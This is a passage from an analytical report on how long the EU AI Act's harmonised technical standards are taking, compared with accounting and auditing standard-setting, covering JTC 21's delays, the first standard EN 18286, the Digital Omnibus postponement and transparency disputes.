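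Three of the four changes in each group needed an early correction, so corrections do not distinguish the scandal-driven changes from the anticipatory ones. With so few cases, even a wide gap would be weak evidence. If three of the scandal-driven changes and only one of the anticipatory ones had needed correcting, randomly reassigning the labels would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction 17 times out of 70, or about a quarter of the time. Corrections also have different causes. The PCAOB replaced its internal-control standard because it cost too much, and under new leadership it cut back QC 1000 after audit firms complained.

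The labels are uncertain. With more weight on the IASB's 2001 project, stock options would belong in the anticipatory group, and the scandal-driven group would lose its best example of a crisis leading to a good standard. The derivatives standard could arguably move into the scandal-driven group, because the 1994 losses may have helped it overcome opposition.

How much work a board had done before the pressure arrived may be a better guide to quality. The FASB had a tested draft on stock options from 1993, and the resulting standard needed little correction. The PCAOB, which had no experience of auditing internal controls on that scale, and the IASB, which wrote its 2008 amendment in days, both had to correct their work. The FASB's 2009 relief for banks is an exception, because the board wrote it in three weeks under a threat and its main idea is still in the rules.

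## The AI Act's technical standards, 2023 to 2026

The EU asked for technical standards on AI before any public failure forced it to, so they count as an anticipatory change. The European Commission sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards bodies, on 22 May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They accepted, and JTC 21, their joint committee on AI formed in 2021, did the drafting. The Commission wanted all the standards by April 2025, but by late 2026 only one of them had legal effect.

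### Ten subjects in 23 months

The request concerns high-risk AI systems. Some are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and others serve sensitive purposes such as hiring or law enforcement. Under Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must manage the software's risks, use suitable data, document the system, keep logs, explain it to the employers who buy it, let people oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, a set of written procedures for meeting these duties. The company could decide for itself how to comply, or it could follow harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal and gain the presumption of conformity.

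The Commission listed ten subjects: risk management, the quality and governance of datasets, logging, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking a system against the law). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the request two years later and kept the same list. It also requires the standards to contain, where applicable, test methods and criteria that an outsider can verify objectively. The standards must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the Commission defined as what the field already accepts as good practice. They may build on standards from ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, only if those fit the Act's definitions and aims.

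These conditions are hard to meet together. A committee can write down accepted good practice for welding or electrical insulation because engineers have been doing both for a century. No such practice existed for testing, for example, whether hiring software respects applicants' fundamental rights.

The timetable was tight as well. CEN and CENELEC's guidance implies that a single standard takes more than 16 months. The Commission gave them 23 months to cover all ten subjects, and legislators did not publish the final law until 14 months into that period.

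### The deadlines

In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" to the European Commission. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered, according to the Commission's later reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. These were basic matters of design, so the drafts can't have been close to finished.

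| When | Expected delivery |
|---|---|
| May 2023, the Commission's request | April 2025 |
| April 2025, CEN and CENELEC's estimate | Some time in 2026 |
| June 2025, the Commission's revised request | 31 August 2025 |
| September 2025, JTC 21's projection | First standards in the second half of 2026 |
| October 2025, CEN and CENELEC's target | Key standards by the end of 2026 |

In June 2025 the Commission gave CEN and CENELEC about ten weeks for work they had already said would run into 2026. It also gave them two months to update their work programme, which left about a week to carry out the new plan. The most likely explanation for this timing is that the formal decision lagged behind events. A request takes time to prepare, and Kroet's April 2025 Euronews article, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, already described August 2025 as the scheduled date. By the time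 the request came out, its deadline was no longer useful for planning.

### Reasons for the delay

JTC 21 is large for a standards committee, with more than 200 registered experts by the Commission's count in January 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation from JTC 21 to member state officials, counted more than 20 countries and listed the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard as one of the problems. The size was partly deliberate. The standards would deal with more than physical safety, so the Commission wanted consumer groups, trade unions and fundamental rights experts to take part. But the committee works by consensus, so each new group can raise objections that the committee has to resolve.

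The existing international standards did not fit the Act. The most obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organisations manage their use of AI. The Commission assessed it against Article 17 and found it unsuitable, mainly because it defines "risk" differently. Suppose the company's hiring software wrongly rejects some older applicants. Under the international standard, the risk is to the organisation, such as a lawsuit or lost customers, so the company might reasonably rank the problem low if few applicants sue. Under the Act, the risk is to the applicants, and it is just as serious if nobody sues.

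JTC 21 could have tried to close such gaps by writing new standards jointly with ISO and IEC, but it declined to do so for two key standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). That avoided negotiating over European law with countries that aren't bound by it, but it also meant more drafting for the Europeans.

The experts' time was limited too. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, listed the standards bodies' limited resources among the causes of the delay, along with the complexity of the subject and the lack of a state of the art for some of the Act's requirements. Most experts have other jobs, and employers or small grants cover their time. In 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened administrative steps and added staff, but neither helps much if the experts disagree.

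These explanations are plausible, but they come mostly from people inside the process, who would naturally rather blame the difficulty of the task than how they organised it. Smith points to delays in other sectors. Makers of wireless devices had no harmonised standards for some of their cybersecurity duties until 2025, so most had to plan for expensive outside inspections. The revision of the European cement standard has taken more than a decade. Cement is not a new technology, so at least some of the delay must come from the European process itself.

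### The emergency measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what they called an exceptional package, meant to get the key standards out by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes:

- A small group, drawn from experts already active in JTC 21, would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing them would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry.
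- If the result of the enquiry was positive, the final formal vote could be skipped. The committee would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, and would start on that version immediately after publication.

Consensus in standards work means that no important interest maintains a serious objection, even if some members disagree, and that the committee has tried to reconcile the different views. The main criticism of the package is that it weakens both conditions. In a working group, a consumer representative can argue over a sentence until the others change it or explain why they won't. Once a small group has taken over the text, that representative can only submit comments, and people who work on standards full-time are more likely to be in the small group.

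Postponing comments to the next edition is the more serious problem. Suppose the enquiry on the logging standard is positive overall, but three countries point out that the standard does not require logs to record which version of the software made a decision. Normally the committee would consider the comment, revise the text and put the new version to a vote. Under the October rules, it could publish the standard as it is and fix the gap in the next edition. If the Commission cited the first edition in the Official Journal, a company could rely on a standard that the committee knew was incomplete.

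CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see every draft, that the enquiry would remain open to everyone, and that the measures were temporary. They also said they had consulted the organisations the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. After a standard is published, the Commission can still refuse to cite it if it is weak, and a member state or the European Parliament can object to it once it has been cited.

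The package's small drafting group is easier to defend than its treatment of comments. Somebody has to finish a long disputed text, and a small group often does this better than a large one. But an open enquiry is worth much less if the committee can wait until after publication to answer the comments. The next edition may also take years, because the committee would be starting it with the same experts and several other standards still to finish. The best argument for the package is that it would shorten the time companies had to manage without standards. In October 2025 the high-risk duties were still due to begin in August 2026, and CEN and CENELEC expected even the accelerated standards only by the end of 2026.

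### EN 18286, the first to finish

CEN and CENELEC opened the public enquiry on EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 30 October 2025. They approved the standard in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and the publication of its reference in the Official Journal, through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274, to 14 October. The standard's drafting lag, counted from the 2023 request, was therefore just under three years and two months, and its application lag was three months.

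CEN and CENELEC were allowed to skip the final vote, but they apparently held one for this standard. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry that includes part of the enquiry draft, records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. The dates are also consistent with a vote, because more than seven months passed between the opening of the enquiry and the approval, enough time to revise the text and vote on it.

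EN 18286 is mainly about Article 17. The company with the hiring software would need, among other things:

- a written strategy for complying with the Act, with named people responsible for it;
- competent staff and enough resources;
- procedures for designing and testing the software, managing its data, and controlling suppliers and later changes;
- monitoring after sale, and a way to report serious incidents and correct faults;
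- regular reviews of whether the system is working.

The draft also had an annex on consulting affected people, in this case job applicants, about their fundamental rights. That annex was informative, so companies did not have to follow it. Other annexes matched the draft's clauses to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and to ISO/IEC 42001, so that a company already using either could build on its existing system.

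EN 18286 is an unusual fit for EU product law in one respect. The Commission's checklist for assessing harmonised standards favours requirements on a product's design and properties over requirements on a company's competence or resources, but the draft of EN 18286 had one clause on competence and another on resources. This was largely unavoidable, because Article 17 places a duty on the company rather than on its software.

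A company can have excellent procedures and still sell hiring software that ranks people badly. The presumption about quality management does not cover whether the software's data are suitable or its rankings accurate. A company would need the other standards for that, and EN 18286 was written to work alongside them. On fundamental rights, for instance, the draft referred readers to an annex of the risk management standard, which was only a working draft at the time. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* said that the new standard "changes everything", which is much too strong while the other standards are missing.

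### The other nine subjects

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, describes all the other requested standards as still under development. The table matches the subjects in the request to the main drafts in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

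| Subject | Article | Draft | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 on quality and governance, prEN 18283 on bias | Both in development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281, for computer vision | In development; ISO and IEC are drafting a standard on language systems |
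| Robustness | 15 | None under that name among the main projects | No separate draft listed; ISO and IEC have a series on neural networks |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

The three parts of prEN 18229 belong to JTC 21's trustworthiness framework. The committee is also preparing a report on how all the standards relate to each other. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, that report will contain no requirements and will not give a presumption of conformity.

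The Commission has not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots, even though the Act provides for such standards. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. Developers can use the code to show how they comply, but they don't get the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would give.

### Moving the law to meet the standards

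The duties for sensitive uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026, and by late 2025 it was clear that companies would have few or no standards by that date. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025). JTC 21 was holding its plenary in Copenhagen that week, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) had announced.

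The Commission wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. Once it decided that enough support existed, the duties would apply six months later for sensitive uses and twelve months later for regulated products. Even without that decision, they would apply by 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products at the latest.

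Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, preferred certainty, so they kept the final dates and dropped the link. Under the Commission's plan, the company with the hiring software might have learned in March 2027 that its duties would start in September, or it might have heard nothing and had until December. It could not have budgeted or signed contracts around a date that depended on a future decision. National authorities would have had the same problem when hiring inspectors.

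The link would also have given some of the experts who write the standards a reason to be slow. Many of them work for companies that will have to comply with the duties, and each month of delay in the committee could have postponed those duties by a month, up to the final dates. There is no evidence that anyone planned to exploit this, and fixed dates remove the incentive.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Postponement |
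|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Parts of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Parliament voted for the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). They entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the old deadline. In the opening paragraphs of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), the legislators attributed the heavier-than-expected compliance burden partly to the late standards and partly to member states' delays in setting up their own authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. The original deadline would therefore have been tight even if the standards had been finished.

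The drawback of fixed dates is that they don't move if the standards are late again. EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to its reference in the Official Journal. A standard that took as long would have to enter its enquiry by 18 December 2026 to gain legal effect by 2 December 2027, and companies would then get it on the day they had to comply. Skipping the formal vote, as the October 2025 measures allow, would save some time, so there is more reason to do it for the remaining drafts than there was for EN 18286. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend it again.

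Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. It preferred to fill the gaps with guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. Guidance would help the hiring company understand its duties, but following it would not lead the authorities to presume that the company had met them.

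### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC don't publish the names of JTC 21's members or the minutes of its meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore identified the members itself. It found 143, and by its count 55% worked for companies or consultancies, 16% in academia and 9% in civil society. It put these findings to the European Commission, which replied in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025).

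The Commission accepted that industry made up the majority of participants, but pointed out that more than 200 experts had registered. The Observatory's 55% represents about 79 people. If exactly 200 experts had registered, 57 were unidentified, and the business share of the whole group could be anywhere from about 40%, if none of the 57 worked in business, to 68%, if all of them did. People from large companies may be easier to identify, which would make 55% too high, but nobody outside the committee can check this.

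A later survey produced a different result. JTC 21's inclusiveness task group, led by a trade union representative, sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. The Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. A self-employed consultant could be an "independent" in the survey and a consultant in the Observatory's count, and members who care about diversity were probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

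Neither count measures influence. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting, whereas the groups that represent the public spread modest budgets across all their standards work. The EU pays ANEC, the consumer body, an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC, the trade union confederation, €366,000 for that work. Still, some of these groups take an active part. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in all the working groups. ECOS, the environmental coalition, mostly just follows the work.

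The Commission also defended industry's role on the grounds that companies will be the main users of the standards and have much of the technical knowledge needed to write them. This is a fair point, and the accounting studies support it to some extent, since audit firms supplied many of the problems that standard setters took up. But it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know which companies are involved.

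### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. That September, the Ombudsman wrote in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that the experts would be making discretionary choices about fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

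The legal argument relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In James Elliott Construction (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must closely monitor how the standards bodies write them. In March 2024, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, it ruled that the public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards that the Commission had already cited.

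The Commission replied that a draft is not yet law, so the second ruling did not apply to drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which charge for standards. It also said it did not hold information on the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only the national body that nominated each expert, and the code of conduct restricts members from revealing who else took part or whom they work for.

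The complainant had also suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI systems. This objection applies to copying the rules in full, but not to the smaller request for a list of names and employers, which wouldn't exclude anybody. The FASB, by comparison, puts comment letters in a public file and names the members who vote against a standard.

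In April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission's president that its answers had clarified its monitoring and its efforts on inclusiveness, but that transparency remained an issue. The letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), noted that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had not decided whether the public interest might also justify disclosing minutes and lists of participants.

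In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration by the Commission, according to the European Ombudsman's case record (2026). Two days later, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she nevertheless called on the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies became more open. An Ombudsman's request does not bind the Commission, which had already told her that the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC were a matter for those bodies.

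## How far the accounting record predicts AI standards

Measured from when the technology came into wide commercial use, the AI Act's first finished standard took about as long as the accounting and auditing standards did. The table gives the three lags for one standard from each case history and for EN 18286, the quality management standard for AI.

| | Computers (SAS 3) | Derivatives (FAS 133) | Data analytics (PCAOB, 2024) | AI (EN 18286) |
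|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide commercial use | 1960 to 1965 | 1982 to 1985 | 2016 to 2018 | 2015 to 2018 |
| Attention lag | 10 to 15 years, including drafting | 1 to 4 years | At most 5½ to 7½ years | 5 to 8 years |
| Drafting lag | Not separable | About 12 years | At least 1 year | 3 years 2 months |
| Application lag | Not known | About 2½ years | 18 months | 3 months to legal effect |
| Wide use to mandatory use | At least 10 to 15 years | 15 to 19 years | 8 to 10 years | 10 to 13 years, to the first duties |

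The AI start date is the least reliable in the table. It is a rough estimate of when ordinary companies began to use machine learning for jobs such as screening applicants and spotting fraud. The Commission's request covers hiring and credit software, which companies were selling long before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Counting from that release would give an attention lag of six months.

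The drafting lag for AI is also a minimum, because it covers only one of the ten subjects in the request. The other nine had been in progress for 42 months by late November 2026. If the last of them arrives when the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, the drafting lag for the whole set will be four and a half years. EN 18286 was probably one of the easier standards to draft, because the committee could borrow from ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Even so, BSI (2026), the British standards body, found that neither of those covered a strategy for complying with the Act, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities.

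### Three starting dates for the AI clock

By Digital Policy Alert's dates, EN 18286 reached adoption in July 2026 and legal effect in October.

| Starting date | Months to adoption | Months to legal effect | Months to the first high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's request, May 2023 | 38 | 41 | 54 |
| Final text of the AI Act, July 2024 | 24 | 27 | 41 |
| Committee approves work on EN 18286, October 2024 | 21 | 24 | 38 |

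The duties for AI in regulated products start later, 62 months after the request.

Counting from the request makes the committee look slower, because it spent the first 14 months working towards a law whose text could still change, which the FASB never had to do. But it also makes the European process look faster, because JTC 21 had already existed for about two years and the Commission had spent part of that time preparing the request. Counting from October 2024, the date Smith gives in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, leaves out earlier work, as timing the derivatives standard from its 1996 exposure draft would.

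*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) cites a 2017 CEN document that gives a median time of 28.5 months from request to finished standard for European standards in general. EN 18286 took about nine months longer than that median.

The first duties will also cover fewer systems than their start date suggests, because most high-risk systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, notes that the 2026 amendments clarified who can use this grace period. A company could therefore sell the same hiring software for years after December 2027 without complying. Accounting standards rarely allow this, because each company has to apply them to its next set of accounts.

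### What differs, and which way it pushes

| Difference from accounting | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Legislators set duties and a deadline before any standard existed | Quicker start, more pressure to cut steps at the end |
| The Commission must accept the text before it has legal effect | Slower, by three months so far |
| Many countries and interest groups decide by consensus | Slower |
| Ten linked standards are in progress at once | Slower, since drafts refer to other unfinished drafts |
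| The technology changes faster | Standards go out of date sooner |
| Companies may prove compliance some other way | Delay is easier to live with |

The need for consensus probably slows AI standards much more than the European Commission's approval does, as the study of internet standards suggested. The SEC also has to approve the PCAOB's standards, and it took ten weeks to approve the 2024 amendments. The FASB needs four votes out of seven, whereas JTC 21 has to reconcile the views of more than 300 experts, by Kilian and colleagues' count, with over 1,000 more in the national committees that follow its work.

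The effect of the AI Act's deadline is harder to judge. It brought the subject onto the agenda early, but the first standard still came 15 months after the original date. The SEC's 1983 freeze on capitalising software costs did push the FASB to issue a rule within two years, and companies that wanted to capitalise their costs had a reason to want that rule quickly. Companies facing the AI Act's duties could benefit from either an early standard or a delay to the duties, and legislators gave them the delay.

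This also changes who bears the burden of a delay. While the FASB debated derivatives, companies could leave their swaps off the balance sheet, and investors went without the information. Under the AI Act, a duty applies from its date whether or not a standard exists, so a late standard first burdens the company, which must work out how to comply on its own. When legislators postponed the duties, they shifted part of that burden to the people the software assesses. Companies therefore have less reason to fight the AI standards than banks had to fight FAS 133, and the twelve years that derivatives took may be a poor guide to how long AI standards will take.

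### One standard, two generations of models

When the Commission sent its request, OpenAI's GPT-4 was two months old. By the time EN 18286 gained legal effect, people were using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which can carry out long tasks on their own.

Suppose the company with the hiring software built its first version on GPT-4 and has since moved to GPT-6. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, does not name any model. But what the company has to do under several clauses depends on the type of model it uses:

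- **Planning (6.1.3).** It must take account of the AI technologies it uses, such as machine learning or systems based on logical rules.
- **Competence (7.2.3).** It must work out how the technology affects the skills its staff need.
- **Versions (9.1.1).** It must be able to trace each version of the software, and should link it to the specific models inside.
- **Suppliers (9.2).** It must set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor them, and keep what they supply within the control of its own quality system.
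- **Planned changes (9.3.4).** It can describe future changes in advance, including those in a model that keeps learning after sale.
- **Monitoring (9.4).** Its checks after sale must suit the technology and, where relevant, cover interactions with other AI systems.

The clause on planned changes is the most useful one here. The company could write in its documentation that it will replace the underlying model only if the gap between the shortlisting rates of older and younger applicants stays below three percentage points. Switching to GPT-6 would then be a planned change if the gap were two points, but a gap of six would put the switch outside the plan and could make it a substantial modification, which would mean assessing the software against the law again.

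The clause on suppliers fits less well. A firm of 20 people can choose between model developers, but it can't inspect how OpenAI trained GPT-6. The draft lets the firm match its criteria to the risk, which helps, but "control" overstates what a small customer can do.

EN 18286 can outlast a generation of models because it leaves others to set the numerical limits. In the example, the company chose the three-point limit itself. According to Smith, one difficulty of drafting is that the text has to suit technologies that don't exist yet, but the committee may not simply let a company pick its controls from a list. The unfinished standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity have to be more specific, so they will probably become outdated faster. The 1998 rule on software costs became outdated because it relied on the order in which companies developed software at the time. An accuracy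 test written for systems that answer one question at a time could become outdated in the same way once systems carry out whole tasks.

### What companies told interviewers

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that develop or use AI in Europe, with between 5 and about 4,000 staff, including the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Most thought the original date of August 2026 impractical. They estimated that complying with a single technical standard, such as the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, usually takes 12 months even with outside help. At the time, the interviewers expected the duties to start six to eight months after the standards were published in the Official Journal.

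Small firms expected high costs. Some estimated about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of the founders' or managers' time. Legal technology firms reported €200,000 to €300,000 a year, and one medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000. A manufacturer said it could document its system's development but did not know which testing methods the authorities would accept. Some firms already under medical device rules were more confident. Few of those interviewed took an active part in writing the standards, and smaller firms mostly blamed a lack of time, money and knowledge.

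The interviews are useful but should be read with some caution. The sample is small and not random, and companies that expect a burden have a reason to describe it as heavy. The interviewers also had interests. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI systems, where Ebel also works. Jäck works for an institute linked to a venture capital firm.

The accounting record supports the companies on timing, though. Companies had two and a half years to prepare for FAS 133 and more than three for the revenue standard, and both effective dates had to be postponed because companies were not ready. If 12 months is the right minimum, the hiring company has just enough time for EN 18286, which gained legal effect thirteen and a half months before the company's duties start. Any other standard would have needed its reference in the Official Journal by 2 December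 2026, and none had one. A company can start work from a public draft, but the text may change.

### Ways of living with the delay

Accounting boards and their regulators found several ways to manage while a standard was late. Each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Accounting precedent | Time and result | AI counterpart | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in the notes (FAS 105, FAS 107) | 4 to 6 years; market values visible nine years early | Duties to tell people about AI use and mark AI content, from August 2026 | Says little about whether a high-risk system works |
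| Derivatives Implementation Group | Answers within months, some after companies had to apply the rule | Commission guidance and published interpretations | Partial, some of it due late |
| Broad auditing principles | Lasted decades; few auditors learned the methods | Articles 9 to 15 of the Act | Apply without standards, but companies are unsure what evidence they need |
| SEC's power to write rules itself | Rarely used, but the 1983 freeze worked | Common specifications | None adopted |
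| AICPA's 1968 guide | About 2 years; voluntary, slow to spread | Code of practice for general-purpose models | About 9 months; most large developers signed |
| PCAOB's promised review of interim standards | Up to nearly 24 years | Next editions of the standards | Not tested |

Requiring disclosure as a stopgap was the most successful of the accounting methods, and the EU has hardly used it for high-risk AI. Under the duties to label AI content, a job applicant will learn that she is talking to a chatbot, but not how often the hiring software rejects people like her. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties together, though they could have kept the original date for some duties to document and register systems and postponed only those that depended on testing. There was a case for postponing them together, because companies did not know what evidence to record. The early derivatives rules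 were easier to follow, since companies already knew the terms of their swaps.

The nearest thing in AI to the derivatives group's answers is a set of documents from the European Commission. One of them, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), interprets the code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing serious risks. It separates risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and gives companies a checklist. The Commission published it in October 2026, about 15 months after the code. The derivatives group's answers had the advantage that the FASB reviewed them in public.

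Some guidance will arrive too late. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for companies' plans to monitor their systems after sale. According to the law firm Steptoe, it must instead issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first companies need their plans. The interviewed companies wanted 12 months for a single standard.

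The Act's requirements already work like the broad auditing principles of the 1960s. The draft of EN 18286 would let a company meet them through harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own method, but the company would have to justify either of the last two with objective evidence. A large company can pay for that. A small one would face a problem similar to that of auditors in the 1970s, when the principle was sound but few people knew how to apply it.

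Common specifications would give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) extended that equal treatment to machinery containing high-risk AI. Kilian and colleagues explain that the Commission's grounds for adopting a common specification include a missed deadline, but it may not act if it expects a harmonised standard within the time that its own specification would take.

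Common specifications can be slow too. The Commission adopted them for some high-risk diagnostic tests in 2022, five years after the law that allowed them. For AI, it would need largely the same experts who are busy in JTC 21. The power to adopt common specifications may be more useful as a threat, as the SEC's power was, but the Commission weakened the threat by saying it had no plans to use the power.

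Independent experts wrote the code of practice for general-purpose AI models between the autumn of 2024 and July 2025, while companies, academics and campaigners commented on successive drafts. It was about ten weeks late, but the work was still fast, partly because the experts decided the text themselves and did not need the agreement of national standards bodies. The task was also easier in some ways, because the code applies to few developers and doesn't give a presumption of conformity. Most of the large developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

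It is still uncertain whether the code works. The Commission could enforce the underlying rules only from 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Most auditors had not adopted the methods in the AICPA's guide nine years later, which suggests that developers may be slow to follow a voluntary text. But a few dozen developers under one regulator are much easier to monitor than thousands of audit firms.

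**Revision.** The history of the PCAOB's interim standards is a good reason to distrust a promise of review that has no date. The EU has one tool the PCAOB lacked. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only while its reference stays in the Official Journal, so the Commission can end the standard's legal effect by removing the reference. It could set the removal date when it first publishes the reference, which would press the committee to finish the next edition by then. But the committee might miss this deadline too, leaving companies without a standard that gives them the presumption.

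### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU is also having standards written for the Cyber Resilience Act, its law on the security of products such as routers, smart locks and operating systems. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission asked the three European standards bodies for these standards in February 2025, and the first appeared on 18 November 2026.

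| | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Final law published | July 2024 | November 2024 |
| Request for standards | May 2023 | February 2025 |
| First standard | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Months from request | 38 | 21 |
| Months from final law | 24 | 24 |
| Main duties begin | December 2027 | December 2027 |

The cybersecurity standard was almost twice as fast as the AI standard when measured from the Commission's request, but the two took the same time when measured from the final law. This suggests that much of the AI committee's apparent slowness came from the Commission's decision to make its request before the law was finished, and that the early request gained the committee little, though one pair of cases can't prove it. Cybersecurity engineers also had far more established practice to write down, so the AI committee may have done relatively well to match them.

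In both programmes the most general standard came out first. The cybersecurity standard sets out common principles for managing security from a product's design to the end of its life. More than 30 others are in progress, many for particular kinds of product, so a maker of smart locks now has general principles to follow but may not yet have a standard for its locks.

The cybersecurity law also relied more on early disclosure. As adopted in 2024, it required manufacturers to report actively exploited weaknesses from September 2026, 15 months before the main duties applied. Reporting did not have to wait for the technical standards, and it should give regulators some early evidence about which weaknesses matter.

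### Wait for consensus, or issue early and revise?

The dispute inside JTC 21 is partly about this choice. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes a tension between meeting the Act's deadline and producing sound standards with broad agreement.

An early standard and a late one can be compared by what each would cost a company. Suppose the hiring company would spend €150,000 proving compliance on its own while no standard exists, and €100,000 adopting a standard whenever one arrives. Waiting would cost it €250,000. An early standard would cost €100,000 plus any revision, so the company is better off with it unless the revision costs more than €150,000. Revising a procedure is usually cheap, but revising a test that the software must pass could mean retraining the model, which might be expensive.

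That sum leaves out the effect on job applicants, who have to live with any serious gap in an early standard until the next edition. The consensus process exists partly to find such gaps. The PCAOB's paragraph on outside information shows what can happen when a board rushes its review of comments.

The accounting record gives little reason to expect that waiting will produce a standard that needs no revision. Three of the four anticipatory changes in the comparison needed early correction, including the derivatives standard, which followed 12 years of work. Issuing early also produced good results when the board was willing to revise, as the PCAOB was with internal-control audits.

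The better argument is for issuing standards early on some subjects and waiting on others. Logging and documentation suit an early standard, because mistakes are easy to correct and the records would be useful whatever the later standards contain. The case for an early standard is weaker for tests of accuracy or bias, where a bad threshold could protect a bad product. In either case, the committee should answer the enquiry comments before publication, even though the emergency rules of October 2025 let it postpone doing so.

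Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that changing the dates mostly gave the EU more time. If she is right, neither approach will help much, because a harmonised standard can only describe how to meet the law, and the committee can't remove a duty that legislators should not have created.

### Would an AI incident improve the standards?

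The hopeful view has a precedent in stock options, where the Enron scandal weakened opposition to a rule the FASB had already worked out. The AI committee also already has drafts. If high-risk software caused a public disaster, national standards bodies might quickly settle their remaining disagreements, and the Commission might use its power to write specifications.

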